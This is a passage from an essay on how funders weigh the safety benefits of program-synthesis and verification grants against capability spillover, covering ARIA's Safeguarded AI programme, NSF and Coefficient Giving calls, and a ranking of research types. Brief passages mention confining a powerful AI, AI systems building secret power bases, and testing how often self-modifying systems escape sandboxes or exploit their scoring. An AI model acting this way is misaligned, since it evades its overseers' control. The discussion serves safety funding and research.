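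How much developers offset depends partly on the safety tax, the extra cost of building a safe AI system compared with an equally capable unsafe one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put this tax into a model of competing developers. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. In simplified notation,

p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

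Here p is performance, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing power used for each. A and B measure how productive that computing power is, while α and β measure how quickly results grow as more of it is used. The size of the safety tax depends on θ. If θ is above zero, higher performance makes safety harder to achieve.

A better program search would raise B, so developers would get more performance from the same computing power. If θ = 1 and safety spending stays the same, a 10% rise in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 9%. When α = 0.5, a developer has to spend 21% more on safety to restore those odds. If θ = 0, the extra performance doesn't lower the odds, because safety costs the same at every level of performance.

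Jensen and colleagues mainly studied what happens when computing power becomes cheaper. Developers can then buy more of both safety and performance, but if the developers are identical, safety falls whenever θ > α/β. For example, if α = β = 0.5 and a developer doubles both kinds of spending, a system's chance of avoiding disaster goes from 80% to about 77% when θ = 1.5, or to about 83% when θ = 0.5. A research method that makes all AI work cheaper, including safety work, could therefore help or harm depending on how steeply the safety tax rises.

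In the model, a funder who subsidises a favoured developer usually improves safety if that developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but often reduces it if the developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious. Safety-conscious here means believing that safety is expensive to achieve. A huge subsidy to one developer can make the outcome as safe as the funder likes, because the others cannot compete and the winner can focus on safety. However, a program-synthesis grant is unlikely to give any developer a lead that large.

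Which developers the research helps most also matters. If the safety tax is high, bringing a weaker developer closer to the leader encourages both to cut corners on safety. If the tax is low, a closer race can be fine, because neither developer gains much by cutting corners. Cheap program-search methods may help small developers most, so the effect of these methods on safety could depend heavily on the tax.

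These results come from a model that Jensen and colleagues solved by computer, in which computing power is the only input and developers cannot join or leave the race. They show that a safety subsidy can backfire for ordinary competitive reasons, but a funder cannot use them to determine how large o is for a particular method.

Safety rules can backfire in a similar way. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the AI less safe. A suitable standard for both can improve safety and performance compared with no standard, because each can rely on the other to do its part. For the proof bet, this suggests caution about rules that require minimal proofs from hospital software suppliers but nothing from the companies whose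 models write the code.

### When more capability pays for more safety

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes a respectable counterargument, that capabilities research can increase the safety budget of a reasonable developer that is in a hurry. A developer whose model is barely useful may refuse to give up any usefulness for safety. If the model becomes much more useful, each additional bit of usefulness is worth less, and the developer may trade some for a safeguard.

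This would make o smaller and might turn some spillover into a benefit. But that depends on the developer being reasonable, and better search methods also reach unreasonable developers. Redwood Research cautions that the model suits only some situations, because the loss of usefulness may account for less than half of what determines whether a safety measure is politically feasible.

A funder can also try to lower the safety tax directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends improving the performance of safe designs, so that developers lose less by choosing them. Its example of such a design is an AI agent that runs more slowly because it explains its reasoning in a form people can follow.

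The library bet has the same aim, and this is probably the best reply to a funder who would reject any project that raises performance. Hobbhahn and Räuker think it plausible that most developers care much more about performance than safety, so a safer model is more likely to spread if it also performs well. Better performance raises w in the benefit-cost model.

The reply works only if the extra performance stays with the safe design. Speeding up an agent's explanations helps only agents that explain themselves, but a faster program search also helps developers who discard the readable programs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends measuring the tradeoff on realistic tasks, and a funder could do this with two tests. In the first, the funder would compare the readable system with an ordinary neural system before and after the funded work, to see whether the performance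 gap had closed. In the second, the funder would add the new search method to the neural system and measure how much it improved. If both systems improve equally, the work has not made the readable system more attractive.

### What is a month worth?

Most close cases depend on the value of h. The original library grant breaks even at h = 0.00095, and the version with half the acceleration breaks even at h = 0.0019. It seems unlikely that anyone could know h precisely enough to be sure whether it is above or below these values.

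A funder can at least work out which beliefs a given value of h implies. If someone thinks that ten extra years of preparation would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 8%, with each month helping equally, then h = 0.12/120 = 0.001. If they think the same ten years would cut it only to 17%, h is 0.00025, and the original grant passes easily. Someone who expects a delay to prolong the world's exposure to some other disaster might even put h below zero.

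Hobbhahn and Räuker list several beliefs that should affect this tradeoff. Extra time is worth more if alignment is very hard, or if powerful AI is so close that even a little acceleration uses up important time. It is worth less if alignment becomes easier as models grow. They also think that if other developers are reckless, safety-minded groups have a reason to advance the technology themselves and control who can use it, even though this speeds up AI.

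A single value of h also doesn't reflect that some months matter more than others. The safety tax may be fairly low for early general AI, at least for risks to human survival, because a system about as capable as a person would struggle to build an independent power base or run a secret research laboratory. The tax may be low again much later, once people and AI systems have discovered how to build minds that are safe by design. On this view, the most dangerous period is in between, when AI is somewhat or moderately more capable than people and the methods for controlling it are still immature.

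Using AI to do AI research probably makes the middle period worse. If AI automates capability research sooner than safety research, the safety tax rises just as more powerful systems arrive. That order is quite likely because capability is easier to score automatically, which makes it easier to train AI to do capability research. If AI automates safety research first, the tax falls. Better AI could also help governments and companies agree to accept a high tax together.

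Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ordinary month before the dangerous period is worth 0.0002 and a month within it is worth 0.003. The original library grant has an expected acceleration of 0.05 months, which is half a month times the 10% chance that the method competes. If the grant only makes the dangerous period start sooner, the expected loss is 10 in a million, well below the benefit. If it shortens the dangerous period itself, leaving less time to fix problems as they appear, the expected loss is 150 in a million, over three times the benefit.

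Half a month of acceleration is much less concerning if it comes from a slightly better coding tool today than if it comes from a method that future AI systems could use to improve themselves. A funder who estimates only the number of months will miss this difference.

The benefit also depends on timing. A language for specifying safety goals could let AI systems do more of the safety research if it is ready before the dangerous period, but it would be worth much less if it arrived five years later.

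### Comparing grants when the numbers are weak

A grant that does more good than harm still has to be better than the other uses of the money. The model is probably more useful for comparing two grants than for deciding whether to approve one, since some of the uncertainty about h affects both.

The version of the library grant with half the acceleration can be compared with an equally expensive grant for a tool that helps people find faulty specifications. Suppose the tool is more likely to produce a usable result (q = 0.05) and developers are fairly likely to adopt it (w = 0.3), but it reduces the risk of catastrophe much less (r = 0.001) and causes an acceleration of 0.005 months, or about four hours.

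| Chances in a million | Library grant | Specification grant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 47.5 | 15 |
| Expected cost | 25 | 5 |
| Net gain | 22.5 | 10 |
| Net gain if a month is worth twice as much | −2.5 | 5 |
| Net gain if developers offset half the benefit | −1.25 | 2.5 |

The library grant has the larger net gain, so a funder who trusted every number would choose it. The specification grant has the better ratio of benefit to cost, 3 compared with 1.9, and it survives both changes to the assumptions. Ranking by this ratio, as Guest and colleagues recommend, is therefore reasonable for a funder who doubts the inputs, even though it sometimes gives up expected value.

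Someone who believes strongly in the library bet could correctly object that r = 0.001 for the specification tool is a guess, and that a ratio between two guesses is no more reliable than a difference between them. If the tool's true r is 0.0003, its benefit is 4.5 in a million and it fails as well. But on these figures, the specification grant can do at most 5 in a million of harm even if the tool is useless, while a useless library method that still sped up neural AI would do five times as much.

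## What can a funder do to limit the spillover?

A funder who likes a program-synthesis project but worries about its spillover can change the terms of the grant. The terms might restrict who does the work, who sees the results or what problems the work may address. Each restriction has drawbacks, and a restriction that removes more benefit than harm makes the grant worse.

The best-documented attempt to limit spillover is by ARIA, whose £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to give AI-made systems mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA attached strict terms to its largest planned award, withdrew the award, and then moved the money to work that it releases for free.

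### ARIA's closed award

ARIA planned to spend £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, on machine learning. The winning team would further train copies of a leading general-purpose model for four tasks: modelling a real situation mathematically, reasoning reliably about that mathematical model, checking that a plan is safe, and training controllers with guarantees. This was an ambitious version of the proof bet. A powerful AI would be confined to a secure facility, where it would produce, say, a controller for a power grid together with a proof, and the grid's operators would run only the controller.

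ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from April of that year, offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to spend three and a half months writing full plans. In June, ARIA opened the competition for the £18 million under the same title. The money would go to a single organisation, and because of the "potential externalities" if its security or risk management fell short, ARIA set demanding conditions:

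- The organisation had to be a British non-profit. For-profit companies could not receive the award and universities could not host the work directly, because ARIA did not expect either to meet its standards of governance and security.
- Its board had to have one mission, which was to make sure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity.
- It needed world-class cybersecurity, including serious protection against leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) and of specific algorithmic ideas.
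- It had to raise at least £3.6 million elsewhere, a fifth of ARIA's contribution.

Despite the bars on companies and universities, either could take part through an affiliated non-profit, sharing staff, money and a brand with it, as long as the non-profit had its own board and legal structure. ARIA still took governance very seriously, giving applicants up to ten pages to explain their science and up to 40 for their organisation.

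"Externalities" had a narrower meaning here than capability spillover. In the April call, ARIA said it worried that people could misuse the new capabilities, and that the capabilities could spread "unintentionally and irreversibly". ARIA wanted to avoid encouraging a race between developers, but it did not give faster AI progress in general as a reason for the terms. It also asked applicants how they would use automated AI research to speed up their own work. A funder who worries mainly about acceleration could copy ARIA's protection against leaks, but would also need a rule about what the organisation may publish or sell. ARIA left that to applicants, who had to propose their own process for reviewing releases.

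### Why ARIA withdrew it

Applications were due on 1 October 2025. Around that date, programme director David Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, which ARIA had reserved the right to do. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the chief executive agreed. In an explanation ARIA published in November, Dalrymple said he now expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon "by default", so a team dedicated to building them was worth much less than when the programme started.

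There was good evidence for this. ARIA later cited a 2025 benchmark in which general-purpose models, with no special training, wrote verified programs from specifications alone for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The award would have run for two years, and a specialised model would have had to stay ahead of general-purpose models during that time. At the rate of progress METR measured in 2026, the length of task that AI can handle grows about a hundredfold in two years.

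ARIA set the award's terms with externalities in mind, but cancelled the award because of doubts about its counterfactual effect, not because it concluded that the spillover would be too large. The cancellation is poor evidence about how dangerous the work would have been, because if the capabilities were coming anyway, the grant would have done less to accelerate them as well as less to improve safety. It also doesn't show whether the terms would have worked, since no organisation ever operated under them.

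General progress in AI undermined the terms in another way. ARIA writes that this progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Guarding one non-profit's models does little to protect the public if anyone can buy similar ones. For the same reason, ARIA cancelled a second planned call for uses of its technology in areas such as energy and transport, and turned to cybersecurity instead.

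A funder could save time by first asking what general progress in AI would achieve without the grant. ARIA's application form asked teams to predict how their results would improve through their own work and through general progress in AI, but they had to answer as part of a plan of up to 50 pages, for an award that ARIA then withdrew. A funder could test ordinary models on the same tasks before announcing funding, repeat the test every few months, and agree in advance to end the grant if those models catch up with the funded work.

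### Moving the money to open tools

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she moves the £18 million to tools for writing specifications and for producing and checking proofs. She does so because AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected and because governments seemed less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. ARIA now puts more weight on helping society withstand attacks and failures.

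The tools are open-source or permissively licensed by default, so that other people can reuse them, examine them and connect them to their own tools. ARIA already planned this in 2025, so it did not change its mind about whether to publish dangerous models when it moved money from work it wanted to restrict to work it wanted to share.

Open tools still have spillover. Ammann wants a proof checker that sits close to the language model and handles many proofs in parallel, so that AI agents can quickly test their ideas. A company training a model on the checker's verdicts would want the same features. Dalrymple welcomed such training as a "win-win", and the new thesis treats the possible downsides mainly as a subject for research.

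ARIA has also relaxed its rules on who may apply. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for verified security software, is open to start-ups, established companies and universities, and by December 2026 ARIA was accepting applications on a rolling basis. ARIA's concern has shifted since 2025 from the work spreading too easily to the work not spreading enough. Teams own the software they build but must publish every specification and proof, because outsiders cannot trust a verified system without inspecting the evidence. If a team takes no steps to put its software into use within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require an open release.

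### Excluding better performance

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried restricting which research it would fund. Its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $20 million over two years in partnership with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures. It excluded proposals that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better results on standard measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. It invited work on program synthesis and verification, among other techniques. Applicants had to state in plain language what safety meant for their system, list their assumptions about its surroundings, and plan how to test their safety claim. NSF returned proposals without review if a required part was missing.

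The exclusion restricts where a project's safety gains come from, but doesn't limit the capability gains that come with them. The forum post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* interpreted it more broadly, as covering all research with high capability externalities. The rule would exclude a proposal to make a self-driving car safer by improving its general accuracy at recognising objects. It would allow a proposal to replace the car's neural controller with a readable program, because the safety comes from readability, even if the project used a new library learner that also halves the computation needed for every other program search.

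The rule is useful against applicants who relabel ordinary capability work, but it would do little about the main problem with the library bet. A funder could add a question about by-products, asking who else could use the method and for what. Applying the rule takes little extra work, since reviewers have to read the proposals anyway. Its main drawback is that it can exclude good safety work in fields where the danger is that a system performs badly. For example, a medical system that misses fewer tumours is safer for patients, even though the improvement is in accuracy.

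The first year's $10.9 million went to only 11 projects, according to the GRASP Laboratory, a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania that won two of the awards. NSF says one project, at Harvard, was for mathematically rigorous ways to keep generative AI within its intended behaviour.

Funders disagree about which organisations they can trust with such work. NSF invited universities, which ARIA had barred from hosting its award directly. *The Alignment Project*, a fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, accepts universities, non-profits and companies after checking each applicant. An organisation's legal form is at best a rough guide to whether it can be trusted, because a university may be unable to keep a secret and a non-profit with one wealthy backer could be as poorly governed as a company.

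### Limiting the domain

Coefficient Giving, a private funder, planned to spend $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. In its *Request for Proposals*, it said it had "seriously considered" whether this might speed up AI by creating useful training data or encouraging developers to chase benchmark scores. It judged that the net effect was more likely to be positive because the sum was fairly small, the projects concerned specific tasks rather than basic improvements to models, and the tools might make AI more transparent and truthful. It also tried to define the scope to avoid encouraging models to act independently or deceive people.

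Part of that call is program synthesis in a narrow domain. Coefficient Giving asked for tools that turn a written explanation into a forecasting model, such as a program in a probabilistic programming language. A reader can inspect and change the assumptions in such a program, which is much harder when a neural network gives only a probability, such as 30%.

Its reasons vary in strength. The small sum is reassuring for work that others already fund, but a small grant for a neglected idea can still have a large effect. The restriction to specific tasks is more convincing, though work on those tasks can still advance AI more broadly. For example, the same call invites systems that generate new questions for training AI forecasters, and an AI that predicts the consequences of events more accurately might also plan better. A funder who limits the domain also needs to check the outputs, because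 a method for producing unlimited training questions is much easier to reuse than a finished forecasting tool.

Limiting the research to specific domains suits a funder who wants safer forecasts or medical devices, but a funder who hopes to replace general-purpose neural networks would have to give up that goal.

### Holding results back

A funder can ask researchers to delay publication, share results with a few trusted groups first, or publish a finding without the code. In the earlier estimate of acceleration, an idea speeds up AI progress by a proportion s, and the grant brings the idea forward by m months. If everyone keeps the secret for e months, and e is shorter than m, the acceleration falls to

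t ≈ s × (m − e)

In the earlier example of a 5% speed-up found ten months early, a six-month embargo cuts the acceleration by 60%, from half a month to a fifth of a month.

The embargo is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected harm from acceleration by more than it reduces the expected safety benefit. The hypothetical library grant had an expected benefit of 47.5 in a million and an expected harm of 50. If the embargo cuts the harm by 60%, to 20, the benefit exceeds the harm unless the embargo also removes more than about 58% of the benefit. The grant for finding faulty specifications had a benefit of 15 and a harm of 5. The same embargo would lower the harm by only 3, so it would make that grant worse if it removed more than a fifth of the benefit. It probably would, because such a tool depends on strangers using it and reporting its mistakes. This is a good reason to publish checkers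 and specification tools freely while keeping tighter control of new search methods.

Publishing an idea but withholding the code may delay others by less than six months. An open-source system matched AlphaEvolve on several problems within five months, without access to its code, and the delay is shorter now that AI agents can do much of the engineering. Withholding the idea is more effective, but then outsiders cannot find its errors. Ramana Kumar could discover the fault in Lean's kernel because the kernel was open to inspection.

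Restrictions may also make hiring harder. In 2025, Google DeepMind tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive generative AI work. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind made 49% of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26. The data company that provided the figures thinks the new rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers.

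That is weak evidence about the embargo. Current and former employees blamed large offers from rivals, low morale, the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and pressure to work on products. OpenAI and Anthropic were growing much faster even though they also keep many of their methods private. But they can pay people extremely well to accept secrecy, which a small safety non-profit can't do, and its researchers may need publications to get their next job. When MIRI chose secrecy for its own project, it expected recruitment to suffer.

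DeepMind's case also shows how a publication rule can serve the wrong purpose. The rule was meant to keep competitors from benefiting, and Nolan notes that it made studies exposing weaknesses in the company's products harder to publish. Those are often the studies the public most needs. A safety funder should therefore write down what researchers may withhold, for how long and who decides, and should not let evidence that a system is unsafe be withheld.

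### Reviewing the work before funding and before release

Some funders ask applicants to describe the risks of their own work, but the results can be poor. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes an experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to submit a list of risks with their grant applications. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety. Very few discussed the environment, and none discussed future effects on society.

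An outside panel seems to do better. Researchers at Stanford University set up an Ethics and Society Review for one of the university's large AI funding programmes. Successful applicants received their money only after discussing their proposal's possible harms with the panel and completing the process. *ESR* (2021) reports that dual use was among the problems the panel raised most often. Of the researchers surveyed or interviewed, 58% felt that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These self-reports don't establish that the review prevented any harm, but they suggest that a review need not drive applicants away.

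Reviewers of program-synthesis proposals could require a team to add its new method to an ordinary neural system and report how much the system improves, which is more specific than asking for a discussion of risks. The team would run this test on an early version, before the funder pays for the rest of the work. AISI's fund pays monthly in arrears against reports on agreed milestones, and a funder with a similar arrangement could stop if the method improved the neural system too much. Payment in arrears is hard on small organisations, which have to cover their costs until the money arrives.

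A funder can require another review before release, when reviewers know far more about the work. ARIA wanted the team that won its £18 million to review publications, access to its models, commercial licences and the release of weights. It also planned for a separate team to look for flaws in how the winner made those decisions. An independent check matters because a team that has spent two years on a result has a strong reason to want it published. The review delays release, though, and cannot undo what has already spread through conversations, job moves or drafts. A short check would be enough for most work on proofs and specifications. But the funder would want a right to postpone release written into the contract from the start, in case the work produces an unexpectedly powerful search method.

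### Which work to fund first

Grant terms can reduce a project's spillover, but the choice of project usually matters more. This ranking orders types of work by how much safety they offer relative to the spillover the grant itself would cause. It is based on judgement as well as evidence, and a good project in a low row could be a better choice than a poor one near the top.

| Rank | Kind of work | Likely safety gain | Main route of spillover | Private investment |
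|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specification elicitation | High, if people use the tools | Clearer goals make coding agents more effective | Little visible |
| 2 | Proof checking | High for independent checkers | Developers use verdicts as training rewards | Heavy for AI that writes proofs, lighter for checkers |
| 3 | Narrow-domain synthesis | Moderate but fairly dependable | Published proofs become training data | Growing |
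| 4 | Extracting programs from neural networks | Possibly high, but unproven | Understanding networks helps people improve them | Unclear |
| 5 | Library learning | A small chance of a large gain | Neural systems borrow the method | Ndea, but the amount is uncertain |
| 6 | General-purpose search | Low | Any developer can adopt it | Substantial |
| 7 | Self-modifying code | Very low | Self-improving systems arrive sooner | Heavy |

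Specification elicitation helps people work out what they want from a system and state it precisely, including things they know but have never written down. It ranks first because a proof is only as useful as its specification. Ammann argues that as AI takes over writing proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people most need to examine those. A method for questioning hospital staff about what their software must never do would be hard to turn into a stronger general model. The work would rank lower if the same tools made coding agents much better at ordinary tasks, or if researchers used them to write reliable scores for AI research. It would also rank lower if general models learned to find faulty specifications without help, because a grant would then add little.

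Proof checking ranks almost as high, if the money goes to checkers people can trust. ARIA's security call includes proof software among its targets because AI systems searching for proofs will find any flaw in it. Another independent checker would give AI companies little, since they can already train with Lean. A faster checker designed for AI agents would help those companies more, so it ranks lower. If training on proofs turned out to improve models only at mathematics and verified code, proof checking could move to first place. If it also made them better at AI research, fast checkers would fall below narrow-domain work.

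Narrow-domain synthesis includes the verified components that ARIA now funds. One suggested target is the part of an SSH server that handles messages from strangers. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote computer, and a single bug in it can expose millions of machines. ARIA's teams will work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify something, one for an independent team to attack it, and one to review the results. The attackers receive £2–3 million, or 10–15% of the £20 million. This money is well spent because they can find dangers that the specification left out.

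The spillover comes from what the teams publish and learn. Verifying seL4, the core of a highly secure operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, so large proofs about real software are scarce and useful for training AI. Teams also keep any tools they build, and ARIA expects AI to be central to their methods. This work would rank higher if hospitals and power companies installed the components quickly, and lower if the teams' most valuable product turned out to be a better general-purpose proving agent.

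Extracting a program from a neural network means rewriting something the network has learned to do as code that does the same thing. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for provably safe AI depends on a step like this. In principle, it adds assurance but no new ability, because the network could already do the task. But nobody has turned a leading language model into a program that people can read. Studies of how networks work, such as those on induction heads, have also already helped engineers design new ones. If researchers extracted a program from a large model and it matched the model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs, this work would become one of the most attractive things to fund. If the main result were instead faster or stronger networks, it would belong in the same category as general-purpose search.

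Library learning could do more for safety than anything ranked above it, but only if it succeeds on a far larger scale than anyone has achieved. Its spillover also tends to grow with its benefits. It is the best candidate for strict terms like those ARIA wrote in 2025, because this is where an early leak would hurt a funder most and quick adoption would help least. Projects that organise existing code so that people can check it should rank above projects that solve new problems. The whole category would rank higher if experiments showed that a new method improved readable systems much more than the neural systems that borrowed it.

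General-purpose search is a lower funding priority because it isn't specific to readable programs. A developer can use it to find Python programs, English instructions or better training code. Companies such as Hiverge and the frontier laboratories already pay for such work, so a typical grant would probably have little effect on safety or capabilities, but one that produced an original idea could cause large spillover. A funder might reconsider if a search method worked only on programs that people could read and check, and if developers of neural networks gained nothing by calling it as a tool.

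Self-modifying code ranks last for funding. Investors already fund it heavily, so one more grant might not speed up the field much, but a small effect is no reason to fund it. A safety funder could support tests of systems that others build, such as measuring how often they try to escape a sandbox or exploit flaws in their scoring function. Self-modifying code would rank higher if somebody built a practical Gödel machine that had to prove each change safe as well as useful before making it.
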